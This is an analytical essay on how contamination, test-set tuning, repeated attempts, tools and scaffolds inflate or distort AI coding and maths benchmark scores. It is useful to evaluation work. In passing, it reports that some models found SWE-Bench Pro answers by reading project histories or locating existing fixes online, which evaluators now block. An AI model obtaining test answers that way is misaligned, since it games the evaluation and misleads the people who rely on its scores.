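The drawback of using the best score ever is that the record depends on how many chances the models had. More sets, testers and runs all tend to raise it. An unusually easy set, or a faulty hidden test that accepts wrong programs, can produce a record that stands for years.

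The record also depends on how the organisers divide up the problems. GPT-5.2 correctly answered nine of the 45 Hard problems from the first three quarters of 2025, which would give it a score of 20% if the problems were pooled. Divided by quarter, the same answers give a record of 33%. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* contains a more extreme case from mathematics. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 problems, or 31%. It solved five of the 28 that OpenAI had access to (18%) and ten of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept from OpenAI (50%). If a question counted the two groups as separate problem sets, the record would be 50% instead of 31%.

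Even a best-ever record can be lower than the combined total for all models, as it was for the four older models on the Hard tier. The best run solved 15 of those 48 mathematics problems, while all models in all runs together solved 17, or 35%. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) made a similar count in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, which covers tasks where an AI system must speed up real software. On 384 of the 450 tasks, or 85.3%, at least one of ten publicly submitted systems matched or beat the reference solution, though any single system may have done so on far fewer.

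### When the latest-set rule fits

A model's score on new problems matters most to someone deciding whether to rely on it for next month's problems. The latest-set rule comes closest to measuring this, because old successes don't count permanently and developers have had less time to train on the problems. It can also show models falling behind if organisers set problems that are difficult for them, which a best-ever score would hide.

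Scores on the latest set are noisy. With about 15 Hard problems in a set, the best score could easily change by 13 points because of two problems, even if the models stayed the same. Sets also differ in difficulty, so a fall from one quarter to the next doesn't by itself show that the models got worse.

The answer also depends on the date, because L(t) is a maximum over the models that someone has tested on the newest set. There may be only two such models a few days after the set appears, and thirty after three months. The answer could therefore be low on 5 January and much higher in March without any new model being released. If the organisers stop adding problems, the newest set will also gradually become out of date.

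### When the fixed-set rule fits

A fixed set is best for comparing models over time, because every model faces the same problems. If GPT-5.2 solves one of the 17 Hard problems from the first quarter of 2025 and a later model solves nine under the same access rules, a change in the problems cannot explain the gap. Luck in the choice of problems also matters less in such a comparison, but it still matters for any claim about Hard problems in general, because 17 problems are a small sample.

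Fixed sets become less useful over time, though, because of contamination and because the best models eventually solve nearly every problem. Vals AI no longer runs LiveCodeBench on new models because the best ones already solve nearly all of it, so a forecasting question that relied on its page would get no further results. SWE-Bench Pro may also become too easy. Its best public score was 43.6% in October 2025, and traders on Manifold have since given a 43% chance that the top score will be at least 90% on 1 January 2027.

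Results on a fixed set of problems can still depend on the machine that runs the tests. Chen and colleagues reran the reference solutions of three software speed benchmarks on four types of cloud machine. The solutions met the benchmarks' own validity rules in every run for 39 of 102 tasks in GSO, 11 of 140 in SWE-Perf and 411 of 498 in SWE-fficiency. Contest results probably depend less on the machine, because a program only has to finish within a time limit, but one that finishes just in time on one machine could fail on another. The set itself may also vary between testers. Inspect Evals has 56 Medium problems for the second quarter of 2025, while NVIDIA's table fits 57. The difference may arise because Inspect Evals' software skips problems with missing tests.

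The choice of a fixed set can also determine which model ranks first. Chen and colleagues compared the official rankings of eight systems that appear on both GSO and SWE-fficiency. The two leaderboards ranked nine of the 28 pairs in opposite order. Part of the disagreement came from the scoring formulas, since SWE-fficiency's gives very heavy weight to a system's worst results. Which company will lead on a named benchmark therefore depends partly on the benchmark's tasks and scoring formula.

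## Before the test: earlier problems in training data and development

Under the best-ever rule, a model released in December 2026 can set the record on problems from early 2025. Solutions to those problems will have been online for well over a year by then. The developer may have trained the model on them or used them to choose between versions, and either would raise its score.

### How old problems raise new scores

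A model that has trained on a problem's solution may reproduce it instead of working it out. This can also happen when the training text contains only a close variant, such as the same puzzle with a different story and variable names. The old solution still works with minor changes, but a search for exact copies won't find the variant.

Developers can also fit a model to public problems without training on them. They save versions of the model during training, called checkpoints, and may release the one that scores best on a public set of problems. They can choose prompts and scaffolds in the same way. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *SWE-rebench* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of software engineering tasks, warns that developers often tune scaffolds on parts of SWE-bench, an older benchmark, and then report their results on that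 same benchmark.

Learning from old problems can also be legitimate. Human contestants practise on past contests, and someone who learns to use segment trees on a 2023 problem can use them again in 2026. A model that learns a general method this way has become better at programming, but memorizing the answer to one problem doesn't help it solve new ones. To tell the two apart, a tester needs new problems of the same difficulty, because memorization raises scores only on the old ones.

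In *CoEval* (2026), researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to memorize 200 public science questions. It then answered all of them correctly and outranked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which scored 84.5%. On 100 new questions of the same kind, GPT-4o mini scored 81% and the small model 74%.

### A simple model of recall

Suppose a model would solve a share u of the problems in a set if they were all new to it, and that it recalls the answers to a share r. If it is equally likely to recall easy and hard problems, its expected score is

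score = r + (1 − r) × u.

A model that recalls the answers to 30% of an old problem set and solves 20% of unseen problems would score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 44% on the old set, more than twice its score on new problems. This assumes that it solves 20% of the problems it doesn't recall. Its score could be as low as 30% if it recalls every problem it could have solved anyway, or as high as 50% if it recalls none of them.

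If a model recalls a share r of the answers and would solve a share u of the problems unaided, recall adds r × (1 − u) to its score. Recall therefore matters most when the problems are hard for the model. Recalling 30% of the answers adds 24 percentage points for a model that would otherwise score 20%, but only 3 for one that would otherwise score 90%. On the Hard tier of LiveCodeBench Pro, the same amount of recall would raise the score of a model that could solve a third of the problems unaided to about 53%, or from five problems out of 15 to eight.

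We can also use the formula to estimate r. If a model scores 44% on old problems and 20% on equally difficult new ones, the estimate is (0.44 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 30%. But if the old problems were easier, so that the model could have solved 35% of them unaided, the estimate falls to 14%. Most of the evidence on contamination is similarly sensitive to differences in difficulty between old and new problems.

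### LiveCodeBench before and after the cut-off

The best-known evidence from contest programming comes from Jain and colleagues, who compared the scores of models from 2023 and 2024 on LiveCodeBench problems from before and after each model's training cut-off or release. A 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, whose release they date to September 2023, solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September. Mistral's coding model, Codestral, scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

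If the later problems were as hard as the older ones, Codestral's eight-point drop would imply that it recalled about 11% of the older ones. But a change in difficulty could easily cause a drop of that size. DeepSeek's drop is so large that a change in difficulty is unlikely to explain it.

DeepSeek's scores fell after August 2023, while those of OpenAI's GPT-4o held up until around its own cut-off in the autumn. If LeetCode had simply started to set harder problems, both should have declined at the same time. DeepSeek's researchers had noticed that their models did better on LeetCode contests from July and August.

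The effect did not appear everywhere. Scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly stable for all the models, and GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large showed no significant change over the months. Contamination seems to have varied a lot between websites and between models, so a tester can't correct for it by subtracting the same number of points from every old score.

### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

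SWE-bench Verified became the standard test of whether AI can do real software engineering. Its 500 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model receives a description of a problem that the project's developers have since fixed, along with the code from before the fix. It has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. The projects and the original fixes are all public.

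In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only the project's name and the problem description, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 was right 76% of the time. Some descriptions mention the file, but o3 was still right 70% of the time on those that didn't. On similar descriptions of mostly newer problems from the same projects, it was right 50% of the time. General knowledge of the projects should have helped with both groups, so the gap suggests that o3 knew something about the benchmark's particular tasks. However, the right files may also have been harder to identify for the newer problems.

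In another test, models saw the lines just before a fix and had to continue the code. They reproduced at least one piece of the fix exactly on 11.7% to 31.6% of tasks, depending on the model. These figures probably overstate how often the models recalled a fix, because 161 of the 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines, which a good programmer might write identically.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and contamination. The company audited 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

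- In 49 tasks, the tests enforced a detail that the description didn't specify. One task asked for a diagram tool to read Python type hints, but the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. A correct solution that used another name would fail.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra features. For example, one description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.
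- The other seven had various other faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones o3 had difficulty with. But 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, not far above the record of 80.9% at the time. Part of the recent slowdown in scores may therefore have come from the tests.

Recall also helps more when tests are faulty. A model that remembers the original fix can supply a detail the task description leaves out, while a better programmer who has never seen the fix may fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, involving the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the possibility that a later version of Django had introduced this parameter.

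To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, each of the three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description. Gemini 3 Flash did so in one case when given little more than the task's ID. GPT-5 could see the original fixes and might have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

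This is convincing evidence that all three models had trained on some of the tasks. But a forecaster can't tell from it how many points to subtract from the models' scores, because OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could reproduce.

### Public and private tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) divides its 1,865 tasks into three groups. One is a held-out set, which the organisers keep from the public and from model developers.

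| Group | Tasks | Source of the code | Tasks public? | Scores public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Yes | Yes |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from startups | No | Yes |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | No | No |

The open-source projects' licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to discourage companies from training on the projects, but the licences don't prevent it. Keeping the held-out tasks secret stops developers from tuning their models on them, but the code and fixes behind those tasks are still on the web, unlike the commercial code, which is private.

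Models score lower on the commercial tasks, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the testing conditions. In the 2025 paper, GPT-5 scored 41.8% on the public tasks and 15.7% on the commercial ones, a gap of 26 points. *SWE-Bench Pro*, a web page by Scale Labs, the company that built the benchmark, describes a drop of only 8 points, from 23.1% to 14.9%. The page lists some runs with a limit of 50 turns and a cap on cost, and others with 250 turns and no cap. The larger gap may therefore come partly from comparing a public run under the looser limits with a commercial run under the tighter ones.

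A more recent comparison uses the same scaffold for both groups of tasks. According to the software vendor Morph, which copied the commercial leaderboard in September 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 15.7 points lower on the commercial tasks than on the public ones, and Muse Spark 1.1 scored 10 points lower. Gaps this large are probably not due to chance alone. But startups' code may be harder to work with than well-documented open-source code, and Deng and colleagues attribute the lower scores to that difficulty.

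The held-out set would allow a fairer comparison, because it resembles the public set and also comes from open-source projects. Scale Labs keeps it for internal use and says it will not publish the results on its public leaderboards.

The best public score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports another audit, in which an AI-assisted review found 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken and human engineers found 249. It also withdraws the recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026.

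The record score of 80.3% looks suspicious because it means the best model passed about 587 tasks, and only 531 are outside the group of 200 that the review considered broken. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 of the broken tasks. About 30 of the 200 had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, which leaves at least 26 passes to explain. The model may have guessed what the tests required, remembered the original fix, or found the answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models found answers by reading the projects' histories.

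To score 90% on this benchmark, a model would have to pass at least 127 of the 200 broken tasks, so a forecast of 90% is partly a forecast about how models will do on those tasks.

Newer benchmarks try to avoid public code altogether. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) has 100 tasks that experts wrote for the benchmark, so no solutions exist on the web. Its developers keep 76 of the tasks private and compared the tasks with 93 public datasets to find any that were too similar. This is stronger protection than a secret selection of public fixes, although testing a commercial model on private tasks usually requires sending them to the model developer's servers.

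### Recall or harder problems?

A model can score lower on new problems simply because they are harder. Private problems can also be easier than public ones. GPT-5.2 Pro did much better on the FrontierMath problems that Epoch AI had kept from OpenAI than on those OpenAI had access to, but this gap is not a good reason to think that access lowered the score.

The same difficulty arises in *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of puzzles written by people. All nine models tested scored lower on puzzles posted after the cut-off than on those from 2020 or earlier. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 66.7% to 60.7%, and Grok 4.7 from 56.5% to 32.0%. Only 56 puzzles were posted after the cut-off, so each drop has a standard error of about eight points, and only three of the nine drops are more than twice that. Weaker models tended to fall further. They may have relied more on recall, or the recent puzzles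 may have been harder in ways that affect weaker models more. The data can't separate these explanations.

Results from mathematics contests are mixed. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on problems from before its cut-off. All three models in the comparison did better on older problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but on some other contests the difference disappeared or reversed, which suggests that recall is not the only cause.

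Grouping problems by difficulty before comparing them can change the conclusion. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) asks AI agents to rediscover published research findings. For each of two agents, it compares scores on findings from before and after the cut-off, separately for easy, medium and hard tasks. Scores were higher on the older findings in three of the six comparisons and lower in the other three. The 40 tasks are too few to detect a modest effect, but the results show no consistent benefit from earlier exposure.

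In contest programming, a tester can use human results to match problems by difficulty. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) ranks the problems in each contest by the share of contestants who solved them and divides them into three groups. Codeforces ratings would serve the same purpose for LiveCodeBench Pro. But o3's results are uneven on problems with the same rating, which shows that neither method matches difficulty for models very closely. A fair comparison therefore needs many problems at each level.

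A better way to keep difficulty constant is to use the same tasks and disguise them. Chen, Yang and colleagues did this with SWE-bench Verified in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026). They reworded the descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered the code, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behavior. For example, the Django class QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. The bug and the hidden tests stayed the same.

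| Model and tasks | Original | Disguised | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, SWE-bench Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 300 of those tasks | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 110 newer tasks | 17.3% | 17.3% | 0 |

Gemini's drop is the largest partly because Chen, Yang and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of contamination. The newer tasks in the last row date from after GPT-5.4 mini's release. The disguise didn't lower the model's score on them, which suggests that the disguise itself doesn't make tasks much harder. However, the model solved only 19 of the 110. A drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been four or five tasks, so this check could miss a smaller effect.

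Almost all of the loss came from changes to the code rather than the descriptions. New names alone lowered the scores of the three models tested on all 500 tasks by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the descriptions lowered one of these models' scores by two points and had no effect on the other two. The models also had to search more. In one Django task, the number of actions rose from 37 to 217, although the final fix was the same.

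The disguise removes useful knowledge of a project as well as memorized answers. A programmer who knows Django well, for example, finds bugs faster when the files have their usual names. But a model may still recognize a task through the disguise, so the lower scores could reflect some recall.

The same researchers also measured recall directly. Human experts revealed each task's description piece by piece and checked whether the model supplied details it had not yet been shown. Every model in this experiment recalled the actual fix or its tests for more than 18% of the tasks. With r at 18%, the simple formula predicts that, without recall, GPT-5.4 mini would score 35%, GPT-5.1 32% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 67%. Their disguised scores were 36%, 36% and 67%. The close match may be partly a coincidence, but it suggests that contamination raised scores on this benchmark by roughly 5 to 15 points.

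### Tuning against a public test set

Repeated testing can inflate a score even if the model never sees an answer. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and a contestant submits 100 sets of random guesses. The contestant reverses the answers in every set that scores below 50%, which raises the average score to about 54%. A majority vote across all the sets then scores nearly 80% on this test, but would score about 50% on new questions.

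Developers can pick the luckiest version of a model even on coding problems, which can't be solved by guessing yes or no. If 20 checkpoints each have a 10% chance of solving any problem, and their successes are independent, the best one will score an average of 26% on a set of 15 problems and about 12.5% on a set of 500. Real checkpoints tend to solve the same problems, which makes the effect smaller, but a large test set still protects against it much better than a small one.

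In 2015 researchers proposed two ways to limit what a developer can learn from a hidden test set. One of them, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt's Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin. If the margin is one point and the previous best is 40%, the Ladder reports 40% for a version that scores 40.6%, so the developer can't tell whether the change helped. It would report the improvement if the version scored 42%.

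The reusable holdout, from Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, compares a model's score on the hidden problems with its score on data the developer already has. If the two scores are close, the developer gets the known score back. If they differ by more than a threshold, the developer gets the hidden score with random noise added. Either way, small changes reveal little about the hidden problems. These methods only work while the organisers control the answers, so they can't protect a benchmark whose problems and tests anyone can download.

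Tuning has done less damage in practice than these examples might suggest. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied 120 Kaggle competitions. Contestants see their score on one part of the test data after each submission, but their score on a private part decides the winner. Kaggle normally divides the data at random, so the two parts are equally difficult.

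In 33 of the 34 competitions that Kaggle scored by accuracy, public and private scores were nearly equal overall. Even among the top 10% of submissions, the gap was usually small. One competition received 24,532 submissions, and its best entries scored about one point lower on the private data. The exceptions included a competition with 90 public test examples and another whose data came from only seven people.

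These results are reassuring about tuning on large test sets. The Allstate competition had almost 60,000 public examples, whereas a quarter's Hard tier has about 15 problems. Kaggle's contestants also never received the test answers, so the study can't show how much a model gains from training on published solutions.

Benjamin Recht and colleagues found something similar for ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark that researchers had used for years. They built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it, but their ranking hardly changed, and the models that had improved most on the old images had also improved on the new ones. If researchers had mainly been fitting their models to the old test set, the later models should have lost their advantage on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images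 were probably slightly harder.

HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. Jain and colleagues compared models' scores on a version of it with their scores on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. A small DeepSeek model scored 60% on the HumanEval version but only 26% on LiveCodeBench. It beat a model about 100 times its size on the HumanEval version, but did much worse than that model on LiveCodeBench. Most models with such gaps were open models that developers had trained further for particular uses. Their extra training data may have resembled HumanEval too closely.

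### Where date filters fail

LiveCodeBench's date filter requires a known cut-off, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that commercial developers often don't disclose where their training data come from. A tester can safely use the release date instead, but it must be the release date of the exact version tested. If a developer releases a model in March and updates it in August under the same name, a problem from May would pass a filter based on the original release, even though the updated model may have trained on its solution. A published cut-off can also mislead if it covers only the initial training and the developer used newer material in later stages.

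A strict date filter leaves few problems. The mathematics comparison that included Gemini 2.5 Pro had only 29 problems dated after all three models' cut-offs, a fifth of its data. When *CurveShift* (2026) kept only LiveCodeBench problems newer than each model, about 15% of the results remained. Each model was also tested on problems from a different period, so differences between models could come from changes in the contests, and *CurveShift* therefore doesn't treat the filtered result as a corrected estimate.

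The 33% score that set the minimum for the 2025 forecast would fail the strictest version of this test, which excludes every problem published before the model's release. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December 2025, and the 15 problems behind its score were from July to September, so all of them would be excluded. An earlier cut-off might allow some or all of them. GPT-5.2 did much worse on the first quarter's Hard problems, which had been public for longer, so failing this test doesn't mean that it recalled its five solutions.

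## During the test: repeated attempts, tools and memory

Even on problems a model has never seen, its score depends on how many answers it may give, what software it may use and what it may remember from earlier problems. The published description of the 2025 forecasting question specifies none of these conditions.

### Estimating pass@k

If a model answers a problem correctly with probability p each time, and its answers are independent, all k of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one is right, which is what pass@k measures, is therefore

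1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A tester doesn't know p. If they draw n answers, count the c correct ones and use c/n in place of p, their estimate of the chance of success over several attempts will be too low on average. Suppose p is 50%, so the true chance that at least one of two answers is correct is 75%, and the tester draws two answers to estimate it. A quarter of the time both are wrong and the estimate is 0%. Half of the time one is right and the estimate is 75%. A quarter of the time both are right and the estimate is 100%. The average estimate is 62.5%.

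Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, avoid this error by counting combinations. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n answers, and C(n − c, k) of these choices contain only wrong ones. The share of choices with at least one correct answer is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

In the example with two answers, this formula gives 100% whenever at least one is right, which happens 75% of the time, so the average estimate is correct. With ten answers, three of them right, it gives a pass@5 of 1 − 21/252, or 92%, while the obvious method gives 83%. The tester applies the formula to each problem and averages the results. Chen, Tworek and colleagues drew 200 answers per problem and reported values of k up to 100.

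They also found that the best temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, depends on k. For one small model it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because varied answers are more likely to include a correct one. A developer who reports both figures may have run the model in two different ways.

### Two models with the same pass@1

Nobody can convert a pass@1 score into a pass@10 score without knowing how the model's successes are spread over the problems. Suppose two models each have a pass@1 of 10%. The first has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while the second always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the others. With ten attempts per problem, the first model's score rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and the second model's stays at 10%. On a quarter's 15 Hard problems, the first model would solve almost ten on average,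 up from 1.5.

Real models are somewhere in between. On the six problems rated 2300 from *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, o3's pass@1 was 43%, and its pass@10 would be about 79%. If o3 had a 43% chance on every problem, its pass@10 would be nearly 100%. But repeated attempts help very little on the hardest of the six, which o3 would have only a 5% chance of solving in ten attempts.

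A few successes on very hard problems can greatly change a comparison. On the 17 Hard problems from the first quarter of 2025, the model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* scored 0.7% without tools, apparently one correct answer in 136. Counted as pass@8, the same answers would score 5.9%, the same as GPT-5.2 scored, probably in a single run.

### Choosing which answer to submit

Pass@k assumes that somebody who knows the hidden tests picks out the correct answer. A programmer who asks a model for 100 programs usually has no such help. Chen, Tworek and colleagues measured the difference on HumanEval with Codex-S, an early OpenAI coding model. A single answer was right 37.7% of the time. When the researchers drew 100 answers and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest average probability, the score was 44.5%. When they used the hidden tests to choose, it was 77.5%. Choosing by probability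 therefore produced about a sixth of the gain that came from choosing with the hidden tests.

Models can choose better if they test their programs. OpenAI entered a specialised system, o1-ioi, in the 2024 IOI, where contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, the system worked as follows:

1. It generated 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask, a part of a problem that earns its own points.
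2. It wrote further programs to produce 256 random test inputs and to check that they were valid.
3. It ran the candidates on these inputs and grouped those that gave identical outputs.
4. It ranked the groups, using a learned scoring function and the results on the public tests, and submitted programs from the best ones.

OpenAI also calculated what the same candidates would have scored under other rules, and later ran o3 on the same problems.

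| System and method of choosing | Submissions per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, random choice | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, its own tests and ranking | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, no choice needed | 10,000 | 362 |
| o3, the 50 answers with the most computation | 50 | 396 |

Choosing carefully which programs to submit added 57 points, and lifting the limit on submissions added another 149. The gold medal threshold was about 360, so the same set of programs could earn either a gold medal or a place in the middle of the field, depending on how many could be submitted.

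Even with a limit on submissions, a system can generate and discard as many programs as its operators will pay for. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) keeps to the 50-submission limit while varying the number of candidate programs generated. With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the score rose from 332 with 50 candidates to 447 with 5,000. On a benchmark that allows one answer per problem, a score can be reported as pass@1 whether the system wrote a single program or wrote 5,000 and submitted one.

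The judge's verdicts can also guide the next attempt. For the 2025 IOI, NVIDIA's researchers gave the model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* up to 50 rounds of 40 candidates each per subtask. From the second round on, the prompt included earlier submissions with their official verdicts, and insights from related subtasks that had gone well. The model scored 439 out of 600, enough for gold, and could reach 508 with up to 5,000 candidates. For the 2025 ICPC World Finals, the researchers generated up to 1,000 solutions per problem, submitted them after some filtering, and solved ten of the 12 problems. Eight of the ten took no more than 100 submissions. With one answer per problem and no tools, the same model solved 28% of LiveCodeBench Pro's Medium problems from the second quarter of 2025 and none of the Hard ones.

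Both kinds of result are real achievements. A company that can easily check answers, for example by running a complete set of tests, may care more about the contest result. The lower scores are more relevant to someone who has to trust the first answer.

### Repeated attempts on LiveCodeBench Pro

Zheng and colleagues measured how much repeated attempts help on LiveCodeBench Pro by recalculating models' ratings for pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. The rating of OpenAI's o4-mini at medium effort rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten. By the benchmark's rating formula, this raises its chance of solving a problem rated 2334 from 4% to 50%. Some of the largest gains were in game theory and other areas where extra attempts allow more guesses, because a contestant can often guess the right rule without proving it.

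The model still scored 0% on the Hard tier, as expected, since a rating of 2334 gives only about a 2% chance of solving even the easiest Hard problems. Extra attempts could matter more on this tier today, because GPT-5.2 can solve some Hard problems. If it solves others only occasionally, extra attempts would raise its score, which they couldn't do for o4-mini.

Zheng and colleagues also used this experiment to try to explain why their rating for o4-mini was lower than OpenAI's. OpenAI had reported a Codeforces rating of 2719 for o4-mini, with access to a terminal and several attempts per problem. Zheng and colleagues got 2116 for o4-mini-high with one attempt and no tools. Allowing ten attempts raised the medium setting's rating to 2334, still almost 400 points below OpenAI's figure, and they conjecture that tools account for most of the remaining gap.

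They didn't test this conjecture by running the model with and without tools, and the comparison has other weaknesses. The figure of 2334 is for the medium setting, and the high setting might have scored higher with ten attempts. The researchers gave it only three because each pass over the problems cost about $200 and the reasoning was sometimes extremely long. The two ratings may also come from different contests and different methods. Zheng and colleagues mention that ratings in some technical reports are calculated as if the model typed its programs instantly, which they say adds 200 to 300 points. If OpenAI did this, it would explain more than half of the remaining gap.

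### What tools add

Tools are likely to help. A model with a terminal can compile its program and run it on the sample cases in the problem statement. It can also write a second program that is slow but obviously correct, and compare the two on thousands of small inputs. OpenAI's o3 does this without being told to, according to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. On other problems, a model can work out small cases by brute force and look for a pattern in the results.

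Models without tools make mistakes that compiling a program and running it on the sample cases would catch. Zheng and colleagues compared 125 rejected programs by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar ability, and found that 45 more of the model's programs than of the people's failed on the sample cases. They also saw unusually many compilation errors from o4-mini-high. They suggest that the model may have learned to rely on a compiler during training and so had little incentive to write flawless code on the first try.

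*Nemotron-Cascade 2* includes the direct comparison that was missing for o4-mini. The researchers ran their model eight times with and without a Python interpreter, which it could call up to 100 times.

| Test | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, August 2024 to May 2025 | 87.2% | 88.4% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, first quarter of 2025, Easy | 88.1% | 91.0% |
| The same quarter, Medium | 39.2% | 45.2% |
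| The same quarter, Hard | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, second quarter of 2025, Easy | 87.0% | 89.3% |
| The same quarter, Medium | 27.6% | 36.8% |
| The same quarter, Hard | 0% | 0% |
| Codeforces rating | 2320 | 2345 |

Tools helped most on the Medium problems. In the second quarter's set, the nine-point gain means about five more problems solved out of 57. The interpreter made little difference where the model already solved nearly all the problems or almost none.

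The Codeforces rating went up by only 25 points, far less than the several hundred that the conjecture about o4-mini would require. One likely reason is that the model was already allowed up to eight submissions per problem. A model that can resubmit after a faulty program gets some of the benefit of testing beforehand, so the effects of tools and repeated attempts overlap and can't simply be added. But o4-mini may have gained more from its tools, since it is a different model and OpenAI gave it a full terminal.

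### One model in different scaffolds

In software engineering tests, the scaffold matters at least as much as the list of tools. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tests every model on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro with the same simple scaffold, Terminus-2, which offers only a command line. To check its set-up, CAIS also ran OpenAI's models in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* lists both results beside the scores the developers reported.

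| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex CLI | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not tested | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not tested | 51.6% |

With 731 tasks, each score has a standard error of just under two points, so chance can't explain the 12- and 15-point gaps for the two smaller models. The smallest GPT-5.4 model scored higher in Codex CLI than the largest did in Terminus-2. For the older GPT-5, CAIS reports a 25-point gap between the scaffolds.

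Which company is ahead depends on the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 beats GPT-5.4 by six points under the common scaffold but trails it by four in the developers' own figures. A common scaffold can put a model at a disadvantage if its developer trained it to work with different software, though it seems fairer overall. The developers' figures are closer to what customers get, but each company can choose the scaffold that suits its model best.

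If an agent can find an existing fix in a project's history or on the web, its score partly measures how well it searches. CAIS now blocks these routes in its own tests and warns that more capable models may find others. Scores from before and after such a change aren't comparable, even for the same model on the same tasks.

### Notes from earlier problems

Ordinary benchmarks give a model each problem separately, so nothing it works out on one problem can help with the next. Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, removed this restriction. Their system keeps a file of notes for the length of a test. If xᵢ is the i-th problem and Mᵢ the notes at that point, the model first writes an answer,

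yᵢ = Gen(xᵢ, Mᵢ),

and then, with a different prompt, revises the notes:

Mᵢ₊₁ = Cur(Mᵢ, xᵢ, yᵢ).

The notes contain methods, pieces of code and warnings about mistakes. The model gets no feedback on which of its answers were right, so it has to judge what is worth keeping. In a second version, the system also looks up the three most similar earlier problems and the model's answers to them, and updates the notes before answering the new problem.

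The researchers included a useful control that has the new instructions but always leaves the notes empty. The table shows it beside an ordinary prompt and the second version of the system.

| Model and test | Ordinary prompt | New instructions, empty notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Game of 24 | 10% | 19% | 99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Game of 24 | 12% | 10% | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AIME 2020–2024 | 6.7% | 30.1% | 40.6% |
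| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPQA Diamond | 59.6% | 60.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro engineering | 53.2% | 51.6% | 51.2% |

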